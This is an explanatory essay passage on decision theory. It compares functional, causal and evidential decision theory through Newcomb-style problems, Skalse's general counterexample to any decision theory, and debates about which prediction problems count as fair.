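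In another of his examples, people who follow FDT live worse lives in the normal course of events. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he is sure would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, life with a child at 10 and never existing at 0, and that his father would have had him unless FDT recommended against it. If f is his probability that his father followed FDT, then FDT values having a child at 10 and not having one at (1 − f) × 100. It therefore recommends having a child if f is above 90%, even though he already exists. A son who followed CDT would stay childless and be happy.

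A reader replied that the story leads to a regress, because the father must have had the same reason to procreate, and so must the grandfather. Schwarz answered that he had meant the link between father and son to be imperfect, and that even then he saw no statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better. Arguably there is one if we impose the same theory on father and son, because a father who followed CDT would have had no son. But this counts in FDT's favour only if failing to exist is a loss to someone, which decision theory can't settle.

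### Treating the bomb as ransomware

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. MacAskill himself uses this connection to explain why FDT recommends Left, but he denies that it matters to someone who has read the note. A better defence has to explain why it should still matter to that person.

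One attempt compares Bomb to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a very similar problem, in which a blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim sends $1,000. Publication would cost the blackmailer and the victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only the payment can stop it, so the blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

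A victim whose policy is to pay always loses $1,000. One whose policy is to refuse loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. Refusing is the better policy if such errors occur less than 0.1% of the time. At an error rate of 0.09% the average loss from refusing is $900, so a follower of FDT refuses even while the program is running. At 0.11% it is $1,100, and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but this seems to be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

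A defender of FDT can read Bomb the same way, with the $100 as the ransom and taking Left as refusing to pay. Refusers almost never face an attack, and the rare victim of a mistaken attack is harmed by a policy that protects everyone else who follows it. If victims paid whenever an attack got through, a good predictor would foresee the payment and no one would be protected.

This makes the recommendation easier to understand, but part of its appeal comes from features that MacAskill removed from Bomb. A company that refuses to pay ransoms may discourage the next attacker, which is an ordinary causal benefit that also counts under CDT. The agent in Bomb is alone in the universe, so her death won't discourage anyone. Her predictor doesn't profit from the $100 either, and can't have planted the bomb to extract it. Only the link between her choice and a forecast made long ago remains, and the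 two sides disagree about that link.

Some defenders add that the agent can't be sure she isn't the simulation. As in Newcomb's problem, this matters only if the simulation is conscious and cares about the real agent, and Bentham's Bulldog rejects both assumptions. Even if we grant them, the argument doesn't reliably lead a causal reasoner to take Left. An agent who expects to take Right might think she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Taking Left would then save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation, but kill her if she is real, so she should take Left only if she values her life at less than $200. But if she expects every copy of herself to take Left, causal reasoning supports Left, because a simulation that took Right would cause a bomb to be placed in the box the real agent will take. As in the games that Cooper and colleagues studied, more than one policy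 is ratifiable.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse between opposed intuitions and proposes treating theories like FDT as accounts of commitment. On that view, many critics could accept much of what FDT recommends as advice about which policies to adopt. They would still deny that someone who found the note without having made a commitment ought to take Left.

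### If the procedure had given another answer

Critics also doubt that FDT is defined well enough to make recommendations. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it outputs "one box" for a given input, it could no more have output "two boxes" than 6288 + 1048 could have equalled 7337. When the agent evaluates the option she doesn't choose, she supposes something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of *counterpossibles*, which are claims about what would follow if something impossible were true, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

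Schwarz explains why the gap is serious. In a mathematical proof, anything follows from a contradiction, so by that standard, if FDT had recommended two-boxing, box B would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars. To avoid this, the agent must stop some consequences from following. But then her suppositions no longer obey the laws of probability, because she remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they entail. MacAskill says that when he tries to imagine arithmetic being different, he imagines a world without atoms, and so without boxes to choose between. He calls FDT a "promissory note" until someone supplies the missing account.

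Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. The agent's task is also narrower, since she only needs to know how a predictor would have responded to a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have her start with a diagram of what depends on what, much as CDT starts with a diagram of causes. Experiments can test a causal diagram, but, as they acknowledge, nobody has an equally good method for finding out what depends on a mathematical function.

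The agent could instead suppose that she decides by a different procedure, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea because the predictor examined her actual procedure. To get the right forecast, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that procedure had behaved differently, which brings back the original difficulty. Schwarz suggests another ordinary supposition, that she is the sort of agent who chooses a given act in this problem. He doesn't see why it should matter that such an agent might not follow FDT.

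Bentham's Bulldog considers asking what the agent would expect if she *learned* that her procedure outputs a certain act. This avoids impossible suppositions, but it turns FDT into updateless EDT. She would then one-box with the predictor who checks only for a gene, and refrain from smoking because smoking is evidence of a lesion. She could consider only the correlations between her choice and other algorithms. But suppose that an algorithm scans people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it and makes them want to smoke. Her choice is now correlated with an algorithm, so under the restricted rule she would again refrain from smoking, although smoking does her no harm.

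FDT also needs an account of when two physical processes carry out the same procedure. MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about this, because it depends on how we interpret their inputs and outputs, as with the calculators whose minus signs are reversed. Under a loose enough interpretation, part of the American economy might match the agent's procedure. She would then have to suppose that this part of the economy changes whenever she considers another option, although it has nothing to do with her choice.

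A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay responds that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements an algorithm may provide a principled answer. That would help when a predictor contains an exact copy of the agent, but few do. The reasoning of a twin or a shrewd observer only resembles the agent's, so the agent still needs to know how much of that reasoning would change if hers did.

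FDT can give opposite advice in nearly identical cases. MacAskill imagines a physical process that inclines some people to one-box and also puts the money in their boxes. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. If someone instead uses the process to predict the choice and then puts in the money, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing, though the process has the same influence as before. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that the original theory may be underdefined, and offers the version that defaults to CDT as a replacement. This version may make the advice clear, but it doesn't make Left more attractive to someone who rejects the policy argument in Bomb.

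### Choosing a policy before knowing enough

Even a precise version of FDT would inherit a problem from updateless choice. The agent judges policies by her *prior*, the probabilities she held before making any observations, so her prior must account for the situations she will meet. In Bomb, the best policy can depend heavily on that prior. If she gives no chance to the predictor being a fraud who guesses at random, a policy of taking Left is best only if she values her life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. If her prior gives fraud one chance in a billion, the limit falls to about $200 billion. At one chance in 10,000, it falls to about $2 million.

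For someone inclined to take Left, the note would be strong evidence of fraud, since a reliable predictor would hardly ever leave it for her. An ordinary reasoner would use that evidence to save her life. The updateless agent accounted for the original probability of fraud when she chose her policy, and she doesn't raise it when she reads the note. If her prior was badly mistaken, she dies following a policy that was never good.

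Soto argues that updateless agents face a general trade-off. An agent who lets her choice depend on a piece of information can respond to what is actually happening, but others may be able to exploit the fact that she will respond. Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay, objects that an updateless agent can learn freely and respond to each fact as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says that the earlier self still has to decide which facts should affect which choices, and that no rule for deciding this works for every set of beliefs she might have.

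The game of chicken illustrates the problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they crash and get −10. Let q be a driver's prior probability that the other will swerve. If she must fix her choice in advance, going straight is worth q − 10 × (1 − q), and swerving is worth −(1 − q). Going straight is better if q is above 0.9.

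Two drivers who each start at q = 0.95 and commit to going straight on that basis will crash. A driver who waited to see what the other did could swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. But if the other driver knew she would wait, he could safely commit to going straight and gain 1 every time. Ignoring information therefore protects her from an opponent who can predict her response, but risks a crash with an opponent who also ignores it.

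It is also unclear which facts her prior should leave out. Suppose the predictor in the counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for $100 if it is even and offering $10,000 if it is odd. Before she calculates the digit, she may think each result equally likely, so a policy of paying appears to be worth $4,950, as with the coin. But if the digit is even, she could never have received the $10,000, and anyone who could have calculated the digit at the start would have known that the policy would only lose her $100.

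A commenter on Soto's essay proposes that the agent update on the results of her own calculations but not on her observations. She would then pay after the coin toss and refuse after calculating the digit. The commenter accepts that she would lose some possible winnings, because such games seem rare and she could sometimes bind herself in advance. Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, doubts there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. Other agents may also decline to update on their calculations if they expect to gain by it, which would leave an agent who does update as exposed as the driver who waits.

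## A game that can be built against any theory

CDT earns less than its rivals in Newcomb's problem, EDT earns less against the termite blackmailer, and FDT does worse among people already facing a threat. Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no theory can avoid such losses in every game, because anyone who can work out what a theory recommends can build a game, with or without a predictor, in which the theory's followers do worse than others.

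### The three cases

Let X be any theory. A host puts $1,000 in a transparent box and works out whether X permits taking a second, opaque box in this game. He leaves the opaque box empty if it does and puts $2,000 in it if it doesn't. The player knows all this and may take either box, but not both.

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act. This excludes a theory that permits only ratifiable options, because some problems have none, but it allows lexical ratificationism. Three cases remain:

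- *X permits only the transparent box.* The opaque box holds $2,000. Followers of X get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- *X permits only the opaque box.* The opaque box is empty. Followers of X get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- *X permits either box, or a random choice between them.* The opaque box is again empty. A follower who takes it with probability p averages (1 − p) × $1,000, and anyone who always takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

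In the first two cases, a theory Y that reverses X's advice earns $1,000 more. In the third, Y recommends the transparent box, and its followers do at least as well as any follower of X. A follower of X who always takes the transparent box ties with them, but she could have obeyed X just as faithfully and left with less. (Skalse remarks that the opaque box would hold $2,000 if one of the things X permitted was taking it for certain, but this contradicts the rule for filling it.)

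FDT illustrates the first case. An agent who follows FDT supposes that her procedure outputs "opaque", sees that the host would then have left that box empty, and takes the $1,000. A follower of CDT in the same game can work out that FDT recommends against the opaque box, so she takes it and gets $2,000.

Patching X with an exception produces a new theory with its own bad game. Let X+ agree with X everywhere except in X's own game, where it recommends the better box. Its followers do as well in that game as anyone. But the host can then fill the boxes according to what X+ permits, and the same three cases arise. The same would happen with any further exception. A single rule meant to cover every such game wouldn't help either, because the host could use whatever theory contained that rule. If X's advice depends on the player's prior, the host can use what X permits to people with that prior.

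### Why the complaints about Newcomb's problem don't apply

In Skalse's game, every player finds the same boxes, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers say that one-boxers get richer because they find better boxes. When the host builds the game against FDT, the opaque box holds $2,000 for every player, and a follower of FDT would get that money if she went against the theory and took the box.

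The host doesn't forecast the player's choice, so a critic can't object that nobody could forecast choices so accurately. The host only has to compute what X permits, which must be possible if anyone is to follow X, and he doesn't need to know which theory the player follows. Her payoff depends only on which box she takes, unlike in a game where a mind reader pays followers of a favoured theory.

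Oesterheld and Conitzer think it is unrealistic to expect a theory to earn the highest possible payoff in every problem. They cite Skalse, who points out that some problems reward people for using a particular theory. That point doesn't fully capture what is unusual about a game that pays people according to what they do. Unlike the Adversarial Offer, though, the game takes no money from people who do badly. Followers of X win either $1,000 or nothing, so the host makes no profit from them.

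### Players who know what their theory permits

CDT's recommendation in its own game is harder to state because it depends on q, the player's probability that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, the opaque box is worth q × $2,000 and the transparent one is worth $1,000. CDT therefore permits only the transparent box if q is below 0.5, only the opaque box if q is above 0.5, and either if q is exactly 0.5. If the host uses the player's initial beliefs, any of the three cases can arise.

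But she can also work out what CDT permits. If CDT permits only the transparent box, she learns that the opaque box is full, and CDT recommends taking it. If CDT permits the opaque box, she learns that it is empty, and CDT recommends the transparent one. The problem remains if CDT permits neither box, because the opaque box then holds $2,000 and CDT recommends taking it. The same happens with any theory that satisfies MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, if its followers know what it permits.

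Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) examines an older puzzle of this kind. Adam may take one box for $10 or two boxes for $20. Mr. Z., whom he trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but taking it to get the $100 would be rational, so Adam wouldn't get the bonus. The same reasoning then applies to taking two. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because if tossing is rational it earns no bonus, and Adam would do better to take both boxes.

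Gaifman compares the puzzle to the liar paradox, which arises from sentences such as "This sentence is false." He argues that the promise gives a deliberating agent no condition he can use, so Adam should ignore the promise in his reasoning and take the $20. Someone who took one box on a whim would still get the bonus.

This works better for Adam than for Skalse's player. Without the promise, Adam has a simple choice between $10 and $20. If Skalse's player ignores the rule for filling the opaque box, she has no idea what is in it, and other people can still use the rule to earn more than she does. A causal theorist could instead accept that CDT sometimes permits none of the options. That would mean giving up Skalse's assumption about satisfactory theories, and CDT would offer no guidance in a game where other people know which box to take.

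Foresight also explains why Skalse's argument doesn't contradict Sjölander's theorem that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory. Payoffs in Skalse's game depend only on acts, as the theorem requires, but when the game is built against personal decision theory, the theory's followers can't know what each act would bring them. If they knew that the opaque box was full, their theory would permit taking it, so the host would have left it empty.

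### Whether the players face the same problem

Skalse considers the reply that the game is unfair but finds no obvious principle for excluding it, though the definitions of fairness that others have proposed need closer examination. Another reply is that followers of X and Y have different evidence, so they aren't facing the same problem. A player who knows she follows X would treat taking the opaque box as a sign that X permits it and that the box is empty, while a follower of Y would not.

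To assess this reply, Skalse defines three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

- They are *physically equivalent* if they have the same possible states and acts, the acts have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
- They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents make the same observations before choosing.
- They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

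In the game built against theory X, followers of X and followers of Y are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But their situations are not epistemically equivalent if they know which theory they follow. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the game doesn't show that Y does better than X in the same problem.

But this requirement would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT who knows that she will one-box expects box B to be full, and a follower of CDT who knows that she will two-box expects it to be empty. By this standard they face different problems, so we can't use the $979,000 gap between their average winnings to judge which theory does better. The comparison is still possible if neither can foresee her own choice. Skalse acknowledges that ruling out the other comparisons may be undesirable.

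Taken literally, the standard is too strict even for ordinary problems. Two students who know they follow different theories disagree about the proposition "I follow EDT", so they couldn't face the same exam problem. A defender of the standard could count only propositions that bear on the payoff. Then the students would face the same problem, but the players in Newcomb's problem still wouldn't, because they disagree about what is in box B.

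### Choosing rightly for less money

X's defender might say instead that X makes the right choice even though others earn more, just as a lottery ticket can be a bad buy even if it wins. Skalse notes that this comparison doesn't quite fit, because what the player knows logically implies what is in the opaque box, whereas a lottery buyer doesn't know how the draw will turn out.

A better version of the reply is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, which gets its followers $1,000, because they would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. FDT's followers reason this way. But Y's followers also seem right to take the opaque box, which gets them $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the player already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of this, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two players face different problems.

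A defender could avoid this conclusion by judging theories and acts separately, as critics of FDT do when they distinguish a good disposition from a rational act. X would then be right to recommend the transparent box, and a player who ignored X and took the opaque box would also choose well. But X would be a poor guide for that player, who could take the extra $1,000 without changing what the host put in the box, whereas in the hitchhiker's case people who would refuse to pay usually never reach town.

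### Earlier versions on LessWrong

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, which the LessWrong user drnickbone posted in 2012, contains earlier games of this sort, built against timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In one of them, box A holds $1,000. Before the player arrives, a predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem. It puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent one-boxes and leaves box B empty if she two-boxes.

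A player who follows TDT treats the simulated choice as linked to her own, so she one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, and so can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The predictor could put as much as $1,000,000 in box A, so others could earn up to twice as much as she does. The post contrasts this with a game called Discrimination, in which the predictor leaves box B empty if it detects that the player herself follows TDT.

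Commenters looked for ways to patch TDT. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a label that doesn't affect their reasoning. If the predictor simulates Alice, Bob can tell that it isn't the simulated program, so it can take both boxes. But the predictor could simulate Bob instead, so each program, label included, still does badly in the game where the predictor simulates it. Programs that treat such labels as important may also fail to cooperate with near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma, though one commenter thinks they could learn to ignore the labels there.

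Another variant doesn't single out TDT. The predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of CDT, who two-boxes, or a follower of TDT, who one-boxes. A player who follows TDT averages $500,000, while one who follows CDT averages $501,000. (The comment describing this game mistakenly gives $500,500 for CDT.) TDT can't do better by recommending both boxes, because the simulated follower of TDT would then two-box as well, and every player who took both boxes would get just $1,000.

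In 2015, *Identity and quining in UDT* called a game like drnickbone's first one the *anti-Newcomb problem*. This time the predictor simulates updateless decision theory (UDT), whose followers choose the policy that looks best in advance. The post argues that UDT goes wrong because its followers identify themselves by their source code and so treat any simulation of that code as themselves. It proposes that an agent should instead ask what its designer should have built. The predictor will simulate UDT whatever the designer builds, so the designer should build a two-boxer, which gets $1,001,000.

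The predictor could also simulate the improved theory, which the post calls XDT.

| XDT's choice | Box B | XDT's followers get | The most anyone can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The post argues that XDT should take both boxes. Nobody can then get more than $1,000, so no other theory beats it. A commenter objects that XDT should take one box, since a million dollars is more than a thousand. XDT can avoid being beaten only by giving up $999,000, so being unbeaten is a doubtful aim for a theory. In Skalse's game, a theory that permits only one of the boxes can't avoid being beaten at all, because someone who takes the other box always earns more.

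### Random bits that the predictor can't see

In the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*, its author suggests protecting a theory with hidden randomness. Suppose a predictor simulates XDT and penalises the player if her choice matches the simulated one. If XDT chooses among all n options with equal probability, using random bits that the predictor can't see, every choice has a 1/n chance of matching. All players then face the same expected penalty.

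A modified form of Skalse's game shows how this can work. The host runs one simulation of X, using separate random bits. He leaves the opaque box empty if the simulated player takes it, and puts in $2,000 otherwise. If X takes the opaque box with probability m, that box is full with probability 1 − m, so X's followers average

m × (1 − m) × $2,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000.

| X's probability of taking the opaque box | X's followers average | The most anyone can average |
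|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 1/4 | $1,125 | $1,500 |
| 1/2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 |

At m = 1/2, both boxes are worth $1,000 on average, so nobody can earn more than X's followers. But as in the anti-Newcomb problem, this isn't the best policy for the followers. They would earn $125 more at m = 1/4, even though others could then earn more than they do.

Hidden randomness doesn't help in Skalse's original game, because the host responds to what X permits, not to a sample of its choices. If X recommends tossing a coin to choose a box, it permits taking the opaque box, so the host leaves that box empty. X's followers average $500, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

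In another game from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a follower of TDT does worse than other players can, even if she randomises. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a follower of TDT is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The player may take one box. A follower of TDT can't have more than a 10% chance of winning, and she reaches 10% by choosing all ten boxes with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, so she averages $100,000 and anyone else can take the million. With more boxes, she would do worse. If the predictor broke ties at random, everyone would have the same 10% chance.

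A predictor could also run many copies of the player and penalise her if her odds resembled XDT's. The hidden-randomness proposal addresses this by giving all her copies the same secret random bits, like a password. The password could determine the odds they use, so a simulation of XDT with a different password would usually behave differently. A commenter objects that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The author replies that many prediction problems would remain, including Newcomb's problem. Hidden bits may therefore protect a theory in a wide class of problems, but not in all.

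### What the construction proves

Skalse's argument shows that, for any theory that always permits at least one act, there is a problem in which following the theory doesn't guarantee doing as well as everyone else. So every theory can be beaten in some problem, even if we exclude problems that pay people directly for following a particular theory. The rival that does better can be different for each theory, and each rival can also be beaten in some game.

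One theory can still be better than another. Suppose X recommends that the student study for his exam, and a second theory recommends that he not study but agrees with X everywhere else. In every game that Skalse's host could build, followers of the two theories would get the same advice and opportunities. X does better on the exam and no worse in those games, so it dominates the second theory over this class of problems, although other theories can still beat X.

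Hoang draws a similar lesson from a theorem that no decision algorithm always satisfies a standard called counterfactual optimization. Hoang concludes that a good algorithm should satisfy the standard often, and compares the theorem to the no-free-lunch theorems about learning.

How often a theory needs to do well depends on which problems its followers are likely to face. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that a game paying a million dollars only to followers of CDT can be matched by one that pays the same amount only to followers of FDT. If we give the two games equal weight, they cancel out, and which theory scores higher depends on other problems. A game built against FDT and one built against a rival could also cancel out, if in each game the targeted theory's followers earned $1,000 less than the other theory's. But the weights needn't be equal, because a host who understands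 only one of the theories can build only the game against that theory, so its followers have more to lose from meeting him.

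## Newcomb's Revenge: which problems are fair tests

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can win every game, and claim only that FDT appears to beat CDT and EDT in every *fair* problem. They informally define a problem as fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They hoped this definition could be made precise, and had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

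Some restriction on which problems count as fair tests is reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It gives bad advice in most problems but does well if a predictor rewards only the people who follow it. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem favours followers of EDT and FDT in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent will choose, however she reaches that choice. If the options were labelled "B" and "both", an alphabetical agent would take only box B and get the million, like anyone else who predictably one-boxes.

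### What the payoffs may depend on

An older distinction, from the work on TDT that led to FDT, makes the idea more exact. It sorts problems by which facts about the agent can affect her payoff:

- In an *action-determined* problem, only the acts she has already performed can affect it.
- In a *decision-determined* problem, the choice she will make, or would make, can affect it too, so a forecast of that choice may count. Her theory, her genes and everything else about her may not.

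The student's exam is action-determined. Newcomb's problem is only decision-determined, because the predictor responds to a choice that the agent has not yet made.

CDT is supposed to be the best theory for action-determined problems. In these problems, being the sort of person who makes a certain choice has no effects until she makes it, so a theory that considers only the effects of her act leaves nothing out. In decision-determined problems, an agent who knew the average payoff of every possible way of choosing could pick the one with the highest. These averages are the same for everyone, so nobody could do better than she would. FDT is meant to choose as this agent would. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so she would match CDT in those problems. If FDT chose as she would, doing well against a predictor would not make its followers do worse in ordinary problems.

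A record of people's choices and payoffs isn't enough to show which class a problem belongs to. Suppose everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. Perhaps everyone who took B carried a gene that reacts badly with it, and anyone without the gene would be ill for only a day. The payoff would then depend on the gene, even though everyone on record who made the same choice had the same outcome.

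Some familiar problems fail this strict test. Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem fails because its rule against randomising makes the payoff depend on how the agent reached her choice. The smoking lesion fails because the payoff depends on a fact about the agent's body that also influences her choice. FDT's advantage over EDT in that problem is therefore outside the class of problems in which FDT is supposed to be best. XOR blackmail is better evidence for FDT, because the termites are a fact about the house and the only fact about the homeowner that matters is whether she would pay.

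### A million for people who would take both boxes

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, taught the problem to undergraduates and found that few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. Many one-boxers would also take only one box if both were transparent, because a commitment to one-boxing makes the million likely. This reasoning suggests that everyone should commit to one-boxing now, in case they ever meet the predictor. The commitment would help in Newcomb's problem and seems to make no difference anywhere else.

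Schwarz replies that being disposed to one-box does affect how an agent fares in other problems. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the player may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would two-box there, and left the box empty if she would one-box.

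Everyone should take both boxes in this game, and every theory discussed so far recommends it. But a follower of FDT, who would one-box in the original problem, finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000. A follower of CDT gets $1,001,000. (Followers of EDT do as badly as followers of FDT.) *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds a mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to people who would one-box in the original problem. If the predictors never make mistakes, the payoffs are:

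| | FDT | CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | +$999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Schwarz sees no reason to call Revenge less fair than Newcomb's problem, since in both games a demon gives a million dollars to people with a certain disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded games like Revenge. One of their examples of unfairness is a mind reader who pays a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Under their definition of fairness, the outcome may depend only on behaviour "in the dilemma at hand", but the payoff in Revenge depends on behaviour in a different one. They could add that anyone can get the million in Newcomb's problem by predictably taking one box, while nothing a committed one-boxer does in Revenge will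 get her more than $1,000. Two-boxers make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, where a person facing an empty box can't get more than $1,000 either.

Where one dilemma ends and another begins also depends partly on how we describe them. Suppose the player faces Newcomb's problem on Monday while the demon watches, and faces Revenge on Tuesday, with the boxes filled according to what she did on Monday. If we treat the two days as a single dilemma, her total depends only on her behaviour within it. One-boxing on Monday brings $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000 over the two days, and two-boxing brings $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000. A follower of FDT who knows the plan will two-box on Monday and tie with a follower of CDT. If she doesn't know the plan, she ends up $1,000 behind, but on Monday she was missing information about the game. The older definition handles this case well, because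 it allows payoffs to depend on a choice in another problem only if the agent faces that problem during the game.

### Whether the predictor may deceive its simulation

In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog used a game like Revenge to argue that FDT doesn't always earn the most. He thinks the game is unfair in precisely the way that Newcomb's problem is, because both tie the money in a box to how someone would choose in a decision problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that FDT loses only if the predictor deceives the simulated player. It proposes four rules for fair problems:

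1. The agent gets to make decisions.
2. The predictor can simulate her perfectly.
3. She knows everything about the situation in advance, including what simulations of her there might be.
4. The predictor can use only what she does in a simulation, and has no other information about her theory.

Suppose the demon in Revenge simulates the player facing Newcomb's problem to learn what she would do there, and the simulated player knows her answer will be used in Revenge. An agent who follows FDT then chooses her output for both situations at once.

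| In the simulated Newcomb's problem | In Revenge | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $0 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

She takes both boxes each time and gets as much as a follower of CDT. To make her lose, the demon has to convince the simulated player that she is facing an ordinary Newcomb's problem, which breaks the third rule.

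A commenter objects that telling the simulated player about Revenge is equivalent to telling her that she is a simulation, so the demon would no longer find out how she would act in a real Newcomb's problem. The author answers that she needs to know only that she might be a simulation, and to assign the correct probability to each possibility.

Her choice in Newcomb's problem then depends on those probabilities, as another of the author's examples shows. In "Mini Newcomb" the prizes are $1 and $1,000. In "Bloody Revenge" a predictor pays $1 billion to people who would two-box in Mini Newcomb. If a follower of FDT thinks she is equally likely to be playing Mini Newcomb for real or to be a simulation for Bloody Revenge, she two-boxes, since one-boxing would gain her at most $999. She one-boxes only if she thinks Bloody Revenge is less than about a millionth as likely as Mini Newcomb. The author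 concludes that Mini Newcomb has no answer until someone specifies which other problems to consider and how much weight to give each. This is a substantial concession because it also applies to the original Newcomb's problem.

The rules also exclude problems that involve no deception. A demon could read an essay in which someone says she would one-box, and then offer her Revenge without deceiving anyone. The rules exclude this demon because it doesn't use a simulation. But they also exclude the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker if he judges people by their faces or their writing, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* later uses that driver as its realistic example of FDT's superiority.

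### How much each problem should count

The reply's other argument accepts that games like Revenge exist and asks how much they matter. It gives each problem a weight, multiplies each theory's payoffs by the weights and adds up the results. Let N, R and A be the weights on Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology. Then

FDT's lead = N × $999,000 − R × $1,000,000 + A × $1,000,000.

FDT is ahead when R − A is below 0.999 × N. (Predictors that are right 99% of the time give almost the same threshold.)

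| Newcomb's problem | Revenge | Apology | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +$333,000 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −$500 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −$200,200 |

These figures assume that FDT's followers one-box in Newcomb's problem whatever the weights are. Suppose instead that they know the weights, and that a player who is told she faces Newcomb's problem can't tell whether she is a simulation for one of the other games. One-boxing then has the higher expected payoff exactly when R − A is below 0.999 × N. Above that threshold, she two-boxes and earns the same as a follower of CDT. If her weights are correct, her expected earnings over the three games are therefore never lower than those of a follower of CDT. She can still lose a million in Revenge if it is rare enough that one-boxing is the better policy.

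The reply gives Revenge and Apology equal weights because they are symmetrical, so they cancel out and FDT wins because of Newcomb's problem. Someone who knows nothing about which game is more common may find this reasonable. But we can't decide which games to pair by appealing to symmetry. Schwarz considers Revenge and the *original* problem completely analogous, and weighting those two equally and leaving out Apology puts CDT $500 ahead.

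A better argument for the reply's choice of pairs comes from reversing the rule within Newcomb's problem, so that the predictor fills box B if it expects the player to take both boxes in this same game. Everyone then takes both and gets $1,001,000, including followers of FDT. As a commenter on the reply notes, FDT switches to two-boxing when one-boxing is obviously a bad decision. Reversing the rule therefore doesn't give CDT a win to offset FDT's lead in the original game. FDT loses in Newcomb's Revenge only because the million depends on a different choice from the one the player is making.

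This still doesn't show that Revenge and Apology should count equally, because games with mirror-image payoffs may not be equally common. A reader of Schwarz's post argues that people constantly decide whether to trust someone by assessing her character, which can have the structure of Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. If so, R is small and FDT does better without any appeal to symmetry. Some everyday situations also resemble Apology. For example, an employer might trust a candidate with a job because she once returned a lost wallet, even though the job is unrelated. But a firm that wants a ruthless negotiator might prefer a candidate who kept the wallet. Another comment on the post points out that people also care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing. If we include these concerns in their payoffs, many of these everyday cases may no longer be Newcomb problems.

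The reply compares the wider class of problems, which may deceive agents or reward them according to their decision theory, to the problems covered by *no-free-lunch theorems*. These results about learning and search show, roughly, that no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. An example from the comments shows how this can happen with decisions. An agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend A, while "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of CDT, recommends B. If the description is as likely to be reversed as true, followers of all four theories average $5.

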